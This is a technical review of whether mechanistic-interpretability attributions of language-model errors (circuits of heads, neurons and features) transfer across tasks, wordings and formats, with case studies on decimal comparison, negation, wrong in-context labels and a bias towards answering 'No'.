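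The size of the circuits partly explains this result. In Llama 3.2 3B, EAP-IG listed an average of 17 to 28 of the 28 MLP blocks per example, depending on the task. In Gemma 2 2B, it listed 20 to 24 of 26. A model that has lost most of its MLP blocks will fail at almost any task, whichever task the list came from. The near-zero gap is therefore strong evidence against treating such a large circuit as the mechanism for one task, but weak evidence about any single attention head.

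Li and Subramani came closest to testing heads when they separated the units shared by two tasks' circuits from the units exclusive to one. For this test they used stricter circuits, containing only units that appeared on every example's list. The shared units were mostly MLP blocks, and most of the heads were not shared. Ablating the shared units did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the units exclusive to one task typically hurt other tasks about as much as it hurt that task, or more. Addition was again the exception, since its exclusive units accounted for 95% of accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks.

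In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 units belonged to all six circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head gave 7.9 times as much attention to the token that marks the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt. Another attended to the tokens relevant to each task, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in the name task. Such a head could easily get a high attribution score for errors on both tasks, because wrong answers also depend on reading the digits or names.

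The cut-off for selecting components also matters, because tasks that overlap at one cut-off may not overlap at another. *K-MSHC* (2025) looked for small sets of heads that Gemma-9B uses for judging grammar, checking arithmetic and solving word problems. The strongest heads overlapped little between tasks, even between the two arithmetic tasks, but weaker heads were often used for several. Similarly, Li and Subramani found that the addition circuit was task-specific in most models when they kept only the top 1% of units.

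### Neurons and features

Neuron circuits were much more task-specific. Their gaps varied with the model and scoring method, from 17.5 points in Llama 3.2 3B to 43.5 in Qwen3 4B. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge were almost the only pair of tasks that shared many neurons. When the lists contained 30% of neurons instead of 10%, the average gap shrank to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and 14.8 under RelP.

The median reuse, however, was only about 4%, so nearly all of the neurons that mattered on one example did not matter on most others. Small stable groups could still exist within this changing set, because each list has about 23,000 of the model's 229,376 neurons, and 4% of a list is more than 900 neurons. Shilov and colleagues looked for such groups by connecting neurons that repeatedly received high scores on the same prompts, and then tested the groups on new text. They cite a 2026 study by Feucht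 and colleagues that found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that perform addition in arithmetic problems and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. In their own tests, though, groups of at most 128 neurons could account for the contribution of even one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, so no small recurring group is known for most predictions.

The units that recur may also be the wrong ones to alter. Ablating the neuron circuit for the name task did not change accuracy on that task. Li and Subramani found a likely reason when they repeated the experiment with features in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the 256 features that recurred across the name examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own highest-scoring features made the right name more than 100,000 times less likely. They concluded that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features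 that select the name differ from example to example. Similarly, if a search for "error features" uses failures that all come from one template, the features they share may encode the template and have no role in the mistake.

In this experiment, features were only slightly better than neurons at being both consistent and specific, even though researchers train features to represent single concepts. Their average specificity gap was 28.3% of a task's original accuracy, against 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and MLP blocks. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of that difference came from addition. Sparse autoencoders with four times as many features did not raise reuse on the three tasks where Li and Subramani tried them.

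Feature circuits contained about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits (226 against 2,242), which makes them easier to inspect. Part of this difference comes from the method. Most features are inactive on any given prompt, and Li and Subramani took the top 10% of only those that received a score, so the feature lists were much shorter to begin with. Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits and sparse autoencoder circuits performed equally well at equal sparsity. Features also require a trained autoencoder for every layer, and at some layers of Gemma 2 2B the autoencoders failed to capture about half of the variation in the model's activity. Neurons are the simpler choice unless good autoencoders already exist for the model.

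### When two scoring methods disagree

EAP-IG and RelP both approximate the effect of patching each unit. They take two prompts with different right answers and multiply the difference in a unit's activity by an estimate of how sensitive the output is to that unit. EAP-IG estimates the sensitivity by averaging gradients over several steps between the two prompts. RelP needs only one backward pass, with modified rules for passing credit from each layer to the one before it.

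EAP-IG and RelP give considerably different results. The rank correlation between their scores for heads and MLP blocks on the same example averaged 0.36. Their circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task overlapped little, as described earlier, and their neuron circuits overlapped even less, with a Jaccard index of 0.16. EAP-IG selected more units from early layers. Its circuits of heads and MLP blocks were also much more important to performance. Compared with ablating random units of the same kinds, ablating these circuits removed an extra 56% of the original accuracy on average, against 11% for RelP's circuits.

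Neurons were more specific than heads and MLP blocks under both methods, so that conclusion does not depend on which method is used, but a claim about a particular component may well. Anyone comparing the top-ranked components on two datasets should score both with the same method, and should not treat a mismatch between papers that used different methods as a failure to transfer. Ablating every head directly avoids the problem. For neurons, an experimenter can use the estimates to make a shortlist, then ablate the shortlisted neurons both singly and in groups.

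### Shared algorithm or general machinery

Merullo and colleagues interpreted the common heads as parts of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani object that high overlap alone can't show whether tasks share an algorithm or just use components that every task needs, and they found substantial overlap even between addition and science questions. The two views are compatible, because Merullo and colleagues had evidence for a shared algorithm in GPT-2 Medium beyond the 78% overlap. They also examined what the heads do and used the name circuit to predict the effect of an intervention on the colour task. Most reports of overlap lack this evidence.

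A head that contributes to two tasks may do something different in each. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes a head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes words related to cities when the task is to name a country's capital, and words related to companies when the task is to name a product's maker. Two tasks can also have only their last step in common. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), heads chosen on symbolic prompts had some effect on prompts in ordinary language. Both versions required a yes or no, so the heads might have been processing the evidence or just producing a yes or no. An experimenter can separate these explanations by adding a target task with the same answer format but unrelated content.

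Low overlap is also inconclusive. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five small models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but connections found only with one group of words also worked for the other groups. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with the same group of words also returned different circuits, apparently because each search found one of several equivalent routes through the model.

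A better test of similarity is to run one task's circuit on the other task. Hanna and colleagues did this by keeping a circuit intact and replacing the activity outside it with activity from a prompt that has a different answer. In this test, grammar and vocabulary tasks clustered separately from tasks that require reasoning or facts, but they did not form a distinct group when the circuits were compared by their connections.

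### From right answers to errors

Li and Subramani scored each unit by its effect on the probability of the correct answer, so their circuits describe how models perform tasks, not why they fail. Attributing an error means finding the units that made a particular wrong token more likely, and those units may be a small part of the circuit or lie outside it.

Some errors occur because a useful circuit is barely active. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, identified the 1% of neurons that mattered most when a model solved sums written in digits. They then measured how strongly the model relied on those neurons for sums written in words. Across 13 models, accuracy was near zero when reliance was weak and rose as reliance increased, though many answers were still wrong. Switching off components is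 unlikely to fix the errors that occur when reliance is weak, because the useful circuit is contributing too little. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium were a similar case.

The results suggest that removing an MLP block blamed for an error, or a head that gathers information on every task, is likely to break right answers on unrelated tasks. They do not show how much harm a small intervention would do, since the ablated circuits contained dozens of components or hundreds to thousands of neurons. Even if the neurons behind right answers are specific to a task, one faulty neuron or head could cause errors on many tasks. Only tests on wrong answers can settle this for error heads or for the neurons that researchers have linked to hallucination. Li and Subramani also studied no model above 4 billion parameters and no task with several reasoning steps.

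An experimenter can adapt their measure to errors by using repair rates instead of accuracy drops. For each task, the experimenter subtracts the average repair rate with other tasks' components from the rate with the task's own components. A gap near zero is evidence of transfer only if both rates are well above the matched random control. If breakage rates are also high on every task, the components are probably general-purpose, and the repairs may only be a side effect of disturbing the model.

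Pooling errors from several datasets before the search can hide whether they come from one fault or several. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for a circuit on an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. This circuit preserved 92% of the model's preference for the right answer on addition and 70% on the box questions. However, the circuit found on addition alone scored −17% on the box questions, and the box circuit scored 12% on addition. The mixed circuit had combined parts of these two circuits and was not a single mechanism for both tasks. A set of "error components" found on pooled failures could likewise repair errors on every dataset in the pool even if no component transfers between datasets, so the search should be run on each dataset separately first.

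## Testing the same task in other wordings and formats

The simplest transfer test keeps the problem the same but changes the prompt, for example by rearranging the layout, writing numbers as words or asking for a different answer word. It makes sense to do this before trying a new task, because a new dataset usually changes both the wording and the calculation. If a repair fails there, researchers can't tell which change was responsible.

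Some errors also depend on the format from the start. A well-known one is the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.8.

### A repair for 9.8 and 9.11

In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Gustavo Sandoval asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" in several formats. With "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, the model answered wrongly in all 1,000 runs. With only "Answer:" after the question, it answered correctly in all 1,000. In the model's official chat format, it was wrong 95% of the time.

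Sandoval builds on *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), in which Levy and Geva argue that models represent numbers digit by digit rather than by size. That could explain the mistake, since 11 is larger than 8, but not why the mistake depends on the format, because the digits are the same in every prompt.

Sandoval looked for the cause using activation patching, which meant storing the model's activity on the plain prompt and copying parts of it into a run on the question-and-answer prompt. Copying a whole layer made the model produce strings of punctuation. Copying only the output of an attention block corrected the answer in all 1,000 runs at layer 10, but did not work at any of the model's other 31 layers. Copying in the opposite direction produced the wrong answer every time.

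The 1,000 runs amount to one test, because Sandoval used greedy decoding (temperature zero) with a fixed random seed and one prompt at a time. The reported confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% therefore does not cover sampling error over different questions. The results for five pairs of numbers are the relevant evidence about other questions.

| Numbers | Plain format | Question-and-answer format | Repaired by patching |
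|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Right | Wrong | Yes |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Right | No error to repair |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Right | No error to repair |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Right | No error to repair |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | No |

Only two pairs produced an error, and the intervention repaired one of them. With so few cases, the Wilson interval for the repair rate is 9% to 91%. The failure on 10.9 and 10.11 is hard to interpret because the model's answer was also unclear in the plain format, so there may have been no correct activity to copy. Sandoval suggests that the model may split two-digit numbers into tokens differently.

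It is unclear what the intervention repaired, even for 9.8 and 9.11. The copied activity came from a run in which the model answered correctly about the same two numbers. Copying it may have improved the comparison, or just pushed the model towards "9.8" or towards the first number in the question. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by reversing the order of the numbers and by copying activity from a plain prompt about a different pair. The intervention also has no direct practical use, because running the plain prompt already gives the right answer.

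### The claim about even-numbered heads

Layer 10 has 32 attention heads. According to Sandoval, copying the activity of any eight even-numbered heads repairs the error, seven are never enough, and no number of odd-numbered heads has any effect. He concludes that even-numbered heads compare numbers and suggests that transformers may generally be organised this way. This would be surprising because, as Trott points out, the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Sandoval's paper also contains conflicting statements about the result.

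| Point | One statement | Conflicting statement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads needed | All 32, with not even partial success from fewer (introduction) | Any eight even-numbered heads (abstract) |
| One even-numbered head alone | 100% success (figure) | 0% success (table of results) |
| Prompt with "Q:" and "A:" | Always gives the error (main text) | Always gives the right answer (appendix) |
| Activity copied | The output of the attention block (main text) | The attention weights, which set the positions a head reads from (appendix) |
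| Pairs of numbers | Four of five successful (appendix) | One repaired, one not, three without an error (table of results) |

It is therefore unclear whether a single even-numbered head is enough. Some of the reported numbers are also hard to reconcile with the methods. Sandoval describes testing every combination of 1 to 16 heads from each group, with 50 trials for each, which makes 131,070 combinations and about 6.6 million runs. He reports a total computing time of 4 to 5 hours on an A100 GPU, which would require more than 360 runs per second, one prompt at a time. In a comparison of several models, he ran each model 10 times but reports error rates such as 95% and 25%, which 10 runs cannot produce. The claim about particular heads needs an independent replication before anyone relies on it.

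NYU Tandon's summary, *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, also misreports the result as a 60% improvement in accuracy with no effect on overall performance. In the paper, 60% is the share of the attention pattern that Sandoval had to replace for the repair to work, and he did not measure the repaired model's performance on other tasks.

Later work on number comparison does not support a division between even and odd heads. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) patched the heads of six models on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". Of the ten heads with the largest effects in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, five were even-numbered, five were odd-numbered, and none were in layer 10. In all four Qwen models, the most important head was odd-numbered. These results contradict the general claim, but they do not directly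 test Sandoval's repair, because the study used different models and whole numbers, and the models' answers were nearly always right.

Bhardia and colleagues found one attribution that held when the format changed. In Qwen2.5-3B, the same two heads had the largest effects whether the numbers had two, four or eight digits. In Llama and Gemma, the information needed for the answer was already present before the layers containing the strongest heads, and the effects were spread over many heads. That would make it harder to find a small set of heads to alter.

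Patching may also attribute to attention heads work that other components do. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), attention heads copy the first number to the position of the second, and MLP neurons then compare them. A patch to the heads could change the answer by changing the neurons' input. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), classifiers that read a model's internal activity identified the larger number much more accurately than the model's own answers did. In such cases, the model may compare the numbers correctly internally but make an error when turning the result into an answer.

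Sandoval also describes earlier work by the research lab Transluce, which attributed the 9.11 error to neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses. Suppressing these neurons reduced the error rate by 21%. Those associations could make "9.11" misleading in any format, so they would not explain why the plain prompt works. Sandoval tried to correct the error by adjusting eight neurons selected by comparing the two formats. This did not fix any of the errors, and most of the neurons were almost equally active in both formats.

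### Known circuits under new wording

Studies of how models produce right answers have tested wording more systematically. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the name-task circuit in GPT-2 small. In the original prompts, John and Mary go to a store and John gives someone a drink. The circuit suppresses the repeated "John", which leaves "Mary" as the answer. They inserted "Mary was happy" between the two events, so that both names occur twice. Suppressing repeated names then no longer favors "Mary", but the model still preferred it about 89% of the time. They also tested a version in which "Mary" occurs three times.

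They measured the logit difference between the two names in the full model, then in the circuit alone, with all other components set to their average activity.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit outperformed the model on the new prompts because the test cut every connection outside the circuit. In the original prompts, "John" was the only repeated name, so the circuit included connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Mary". The circuit therefore always suppressed "John", whereas in the full model one of the inhibition heads divided its attention between the two names.

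When Nainani and colleagues looked for circuits on the new prompts, they found the same 26 components, with 10 or 20 extra connections from the repeated "Mary". They started from the original circuit, which favours a high overlap, but they also tested the other heads and found no important additions. Although the components were the same, the original circuit could not explain why the model did worse on the new prompts, because the cause was in connections that had not mattered before. An experimenter should therefore test an attribution by intervening in the full model under the new wording, rather than relying on the performance of an isolated circuit.

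The order of the names also affected the model's logit difference. When each name appeared twice, the difference was 2.83 with "Mary" first and 1.20 with "John" first. If the source prompts mostly use one order and the target prompts the other, an experimenter could mistake this effect for a difference between datasets.

More recent studies have found less overlap between templates. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M shared few connections across different templates of the same task, including the name task. The paper concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since the number of templates is unlimited. *Query Circuits* (2025) did find a small common core when it compared circuits for several paraphrases of one name-task prompt. Each circuit was limited to 500 connections, and 66 connections appeared in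 all of them.

The kind of rewording also matters. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that rate or classify text. For one task in Qwen2.5-7B, rewording the instruction left a 75% overlap in connections. Two halves of the original data overlapped by 65% to 70%, so the new wording made no more difference than a new sample of questions. When the labels that introduce each part of the prompt were also renamed, the overlap fell by another 10 to 25 percentage points across the tasks and models tested. The overlap in components stayed above 45% throughout. A test that only paraphrases the instruction could easily miss a dependence on labels or layout.

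Transfer between two templates can also work in only one direction. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) examined how a model makes a verb agree with its subject. Patching activity from one sentence template into another usually worked about as well as patching within a template. The exception was activity from the simplest template, which did not work in the longer ones, even though activity from the longer ones worked in it. Adding an adverb just before the verb also weakened the effect. A repair found on short, clean prompts may therefore fail on longer ones, even if a repair found on longer prompts works on short ones.

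### From symbols to sentences

Researchers often use artificial prompts to choose components because they are easier to control. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* measured how much of the result from such prompts carries over to ordinary language. The artificial prompts contained long strings of the letters B and C, and the researchers looked for attention heads that made the model's choice between two answer words depend on the number of each letter. The language prompts contained 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and the model had to say whether more reports supported one state than the other. Pythia-410M answered 77.2% of these questions correctly.

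Ablating eight heads chosen on the language prompts lowered accuracy by 15.2 percentage points, compared with 8.2 points for eight heads chosen on the artificial prompts and 0.8 points for random heads from the same layers. After subtracting the random effect, the heads chosen on the artificial prompts had about half the effect of those chosen on the language prompts. The researchers' own measure, which uses logit differences, gave a similar ratio of 0.56. In a larger test with three models, the average ratios were between 0.44 and 0.56.

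Changing the answer words sometimes reduced transfer sharply. The researchers chose one set of heads using artificial prompts with the answers "various" and "successful". Ablating these heads removed 77% of the effect of the letter counts when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Ablating heads chosen specifically for "cat" and "dog" removed 64%. Only 6% of the 1,024 combinations of letter order and answer words met the researchers' standard for strong transfer.

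An experimenter testing error heads should vary the answer words, because a head may just favour "No". The language test did not do this, since it kept the answers "yes" and "no" throughout. The attribution also sometimes failed when the letters were rearranged. For some pairs of arrangements, patching the heads chosen on one arrangement matched the expected change on the other less closely than patching nothing.

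### From digits to number words

De Varda and colleagues compared sums written in digits with sums written in English, Spanish and Italian number words. They identified the top 1% of neurons separately for each format, which shows how much the sets overlap.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average Jaccard index with the neurons for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
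| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Two random sets of this size would have an index of about 0.005, so all three overlaps are far above chance. Even for English, though, only about a quarter of the neurons in one set were also in the other. Models with more overlap between digits and English words were generally more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75.

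The researchers also tested the neurons by patching them. They gave a model the sum with plus and minus swapped, then restored the digit neurons' activity from the original sum. This moved the model's preference back towards its original answer more strongly on sums that it normally got right. This link with correctness was much weaker for random neurons from the same layers. The digit neurons therefore seem to contribute to correct answers in words as well.

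Neurons selected from wrong answers, however, barely predicted whether the model would answer correctly when sums were written in words. The attribution scores measured support for whatever answer the model gave, which on failed problems was a wrong one. In Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues selected one set of neurons from 1,600 correct answers to sums written in digits and another from 400 wrong answers. How strongly the model used the first set on a sum written in words predicted whether it would answer correctly, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.38. For the second set, the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.11.

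Thus only the attribution made on right answers was informative about a new notation. The wrong answers were fewer and may have had several causes, in which case averaging over them would not identify any one fault. The experiment also tested only prediction. Testing whether the neurons behind errors on problems written in digits also cause errors on problems written in words would require switching those neurons off and counting how many wrong answers become right.

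### Failures under negation

Adding "not" to a question changes the right answer as well as the wording, so negation is a harder test than paraphrase. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the models had answered the original question correctly, they repeated that answer, such as "Madrid", 37% to 71% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna about 52%.

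In Gemma 3 12B, the researchers found attention heads that help retrieve the original answer and do so less when the question contains a negation. They also found MLP neurons that promote an alternative, such as "Paris". Mostly the same heads and neurons ranked highly across six benchmarks. They were also active when the model failed, but they responded less to the negation. One head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, and from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed.

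Doubling the neurons' response changed 41% of the repeated answers. Removing what the selected heads took from words such as "Spain" changed 5%, and doing both changed 42%. The ranking of components held across datasets, but altering them left more than half of the errors in place. Some of the changed answers may still have been wrong, so the share corrected could be lower.

Yoon and colleagues had more success with a training method that pushes harder against the original answer when the model is more confident in it. They trained the model on one set of factual questions. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on new questions from that set, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on five other benchmarks. Average performance on four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%. The method adjusts the model's output probabilities and does not target particular heads or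 neurons, so the gains on other benchmarks are not evidence that the heads or neurons blamed for the errors caused them.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the overall share of changed answers by about as much, but lowered it for one group of questions. For each type of answer, there was one alternative the model gave most often, such as "Paris" for capitals. When that alternative was also the answer the model had to avoid, fine-tuning reduced the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%. The model had learned to rely on a few substitutes. The researchers saw this drop only when they separated the questions by their original answer.

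## Transfer of heads that copy wrong examples or favour the answer No

Two early studies tested attributions on new datasets, not just new wordings. Each identified attention heads on one dataset, then changed a model's answers on many others by altering those heads. The first, from 2023, looked at models that copy wrong labels from examples in the prompt, and the second, from 2024, looked at models that answer "No" too often.

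### Copying wrong labels

A prompt can show a model how to do a task by giving solved examples before the question. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied what happens when the examples are wrong. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, up to 40 examples from a classification dataset. In some prompts every label was consistently wrong, with all positive film reviews marked negative, for example. With 40 such examples, accuracy was 28 percentage points lower than with correct labels. On datasets with more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the wrong label that matched the examples, so it was copying their pattern and not just guessing.

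The copying seemed to happen in the later attention layers. When Halawi and colleagues removed all the attention heads after layer 16, average accuracy with wrongly labelled examples rose from 37.4% to 47.6%, while accuracy with correctly labelled ones fell by only one point. Removing the later MLP blocks made almost no difference. But removing the later heads did not help in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters.

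They then looked for individual heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copies what came next. Halawi and colleagues looked for "false induction heads", which attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the question and promote those labels even when they are wrong. They ranked heads with a prefix-matching score:

$$PM^h = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{same class}} A^h(y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{other classes}} A^h(y_i)$$

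Here $A^h(y_i)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to the label of example $i$ when the model processes the question, and $L$ is the number of possible labels. Suppose the three possible labels are for vegetables, sports and animals, and the question is about a beet. A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of vegetable examples, and a total of 0.2 on the labels of sport and animal examples, scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that divides its attention equally among the three classes scores zero.

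Halawi and colleagues computed the scores on a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals, and selected the five highest-scoring of GPT-J's 448 heads. On that dataset, these heads raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than that of the right one, compared with about zero for random heads. The team then set the five heads to zero on 14 real datasets covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, logical inference and topic. This shrank the gap between accuracy with correctly labelled examples and accuracy with wrongly labelled ones by 38.9% on average.

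### Where removing these heads did not help

The gap can shrink because accuracy rises with wrong labels or falls with correct ones. Halawi and colleagues reported the change in the gap and the change in accuracy with correct labels. The last column below gives the change in accuracy with wrong labels, calculated from those two figures.

| Dataset | Original gap | Reduction in gap | Change with correct labels | Change with wrong labels |
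|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Phrasebank (sentiment) | 40.2 points | 33% | +2.3 points | +15.4 points |
| Poem Sentiment | 28.5 points | 31% | +1.7 points | +10.4 points |
| SICK (inference) | 36.6 points | 15% | −3.6 points | +2.0 points |
| TREC (question types) | 34.1 points | 18% | −5.9 points | +0.2 points |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 8.2 points | 62% | −5.7 points | −0.6 points |

The heads clearly transferred to the two sentiment datasets. MRPC had the largest percentage reduction of the five, but all of it came from lower accuracy with correct labels. On TREC and SICK, accuracy with wrong labels rose by at most 2 points, which is within sampling error for 1,000 prompts. The 38.9% average therefore overstates how many errors the intervention repaired.

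Transfer was weaker when only half the labels were wrong. The average reduction fell to 15.1%, and on several datasets the chosen heads did no better than five random ones.

| Dataset, half the labels wrong | Reduction in gap, chosen heads | Reduction in gap, random heads |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 89% | 24% |
| AGNews (topic) | 47% | 9% |
| Ethos (hate speech) | −5% | 7% |
| TweetEval-Atheism | −11% | 3% |
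| SICK | −20% | −11% |
| TweetEval-Hate | −36% | −36% |

A negative number means the gap widened. On SICK, accuracy with correct labels also fell by 9.4 points, so accuracy with half the labels wrong must have fallen by more.

Removing the random heads widened the gap by 16.5% on average, which makes the chosen heads look much better by comparison. But most of that figure comes from RTE, an inference dataset where the gap was only 6.2 points even with every label wrong, so small changes produce large percentages. Without RTE, removing the chosen heads narrows the gap by about 13% on average, while removing the random ones widens it by about 1%. Halawi and colleagues used only one random set for this comparison and did not match it to the chosen heads by layer, so the control is weak.

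The heads probably copy right labels as well as wrong ones. Copying is therefore often useful when half the labels are right, although it always misleads the model when they are all wrong. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova found that removing even a few induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B lowered performance by up to about 32% on tasks that require recognising an abstract pattern, bringing the models close to random guessing. A "false induction head" may be an ordinary induction head given false examples, so switching it off permanently would be risky.

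### Tests on newer models

A similar experiment on newer models found modest transfer between two tasks. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, put a single wrong example among several correct ones. One task was to work out which arithmetic operation the examples used, and the other was to learn the meanings of invented words. The wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average across four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. When it made Qwen3-4B change a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, the new answer followed the wrong example's operation 81% of the time.

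Jiao and colleagues identified two groups of heads. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in early and middle layers, attend strongly to one example's position and change their output sharply when that example is wrong. "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, reduce their support for the correct rule when a wrong example appears. They ranked the heads in each group separately for each task. In Qwen3-4B, 10 of the top 20 susceptible heads were the same for both tasks, but only 4 of the top 20 vulnerability heads were. Two random sets of 20 from the model's 1,152 heads would share fewer than one head on average.

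They then removed the ten most susceptible heads found with the invented words and tested the models on the arithmetic task. Performance with a wrong example improved by 3.8% on average, compared with 3.2% when they removed the arithmetic task's own ten most susceptible heads. Removing ten random heads made performance about 4.6% worse. The heads found with the invented words thus worked about as well as the arithmetic task's own, but neither set helped much. These figures are also relative changes on prompts that contain a wrong example, so they do not include any harm to performance on prompts without one.

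Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found a related problem in the later attention layers of six models, which completed sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Stopping the heads in these layers from reading anything except the first and the current token raised accuracy on negated prompts by 8 to 21 points, depending on the model. So the same kind of fault appears in models newer than GPT-J. However, Zhou and colleagues chose the layer at which to start blocking by its accuracy on the same 648 prompts, so the gains may be somewhat inflated. The experiment also does not test transfer to another dataset.

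### Heads that attend to the word "No"

Models also make errors that depend on the answer options in the instruction. Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) turned reasoning datasets into yes–no questions by proposing an answer and asking whether it was right (*Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*). The models answered "No" too often. When the proposed answer to a GSM8K school mathematics problem was correct, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct answered "Yes" only 34% of the time.

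Each prompt began with an instruction to answer Yes or No. Yu and colleagues suspected that some heads paid more attention to the "No" in this instruction than to the "Yes". Their negative attention score for a head is

$$NAS = \sum_i \left(A_{i,\text{Yes}} + A_{i,\text{No}}\right)\log\frac{A_{i,\text{No}}}{A_{i,\text{Yes}}}$$

where $A_{i,\text{No}}$ is the attention that the head gives to "No" from position $i$, and the sum covers the positions after the instruction. The first factor is large when the head attends strongly to the two words, and the second is positive when it prefers "No". If a head gives 0.3 to "No" and 0.1 to "Yes" at one position, that position adds 0.4 × log 3, or about 0.44. If the values are 0.03 and 0.01, it adds only 0.044.

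The total score across all heads correlated with the model's confidence in "No" at 0.36 to 0.63, depending on the model. Yu and colleagues then listed the 100 highest-scoring heads separately for multi-hop questions (which require combining several facts), mathematics and logic. The lists overlapped far more than two random sets of 100 heads would.

| Model | Heads in the model | Observed overlap | Overlap by chance |
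|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 1,024 | 74% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 76% | 10% |
| Qwen2-7B | 784 | 74% | 13% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 448 | 80% | 22% |

This baseline makes the result look stronger than it is, because Yu and colleagues did not choose from all the heads. A head qualified only if it was among the 200 highest-scoring on at least 90% of the questions, and at most 222 heads can meet that condition. If the same heads qualified in every domain, random choices among them would overlap by at least 45%. All the prompts in this comparison also used yes–no answers, so many heads may have qualified only because they attend to the answer options.

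Word order could also explain a high score. "No" came after "Yes" in all three instructions that Yu and colleagues used, so a head that favours the later of two options would score highly even if it had no connection to negation. Recomputing the score with "No or Yes" would separate these explanations.

### Tuning heads found on HotpotQA

Yu and colleagues next tried to correct the bias without removing any heads. They took multi-hop questions from HotpotQA that the model could answer from memory, and asked it to confirm the right answer. They selected up to 30 heads with high scores on these questions, then trained them one at a time on the cases where the model had wrongly said "No". The training changed only the weights that determine where a head attends. They stopped training a head if its score fell too far, and reversed the change if the head's score or the model's total score ended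 up higher than before.

They tested the tuned models on five other datasets and repeated the training with randomly chosen heads. The results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct were as follows.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy, chosen heads tuned | Accuracy, random heads tuned | "Yes" when correct, before | "Yes" when correct, chosen heads tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (multi-hop) | 87.1% | 87.7% | 87.0% | 79.5% | 87.5% |
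| MuSiQue (multi-hop) | 72.0% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 55.5% | 68.3% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 53.7% | 54.5% | 55.4% | 33.6% | 83.8% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 56.3% | 54.9% | 56.2% | 53.0% | 87.4% |
| AR-LSAT (logic) | 51.3% | 51.8% | 51.8% | 29.7% | 44.4% |

The tuning made the model say "Yes" more often on every dataset, but accuracy rose clearly only on MuSiQue, which is similar to HotpotQA. On GSM8K, the model did not get better at recognising right answers. The share of correct proposals it accepted rose by 50 percentage points, but the share of incorrect proposals it accepted rose by about the same amount, from roughly 24% to 74%.

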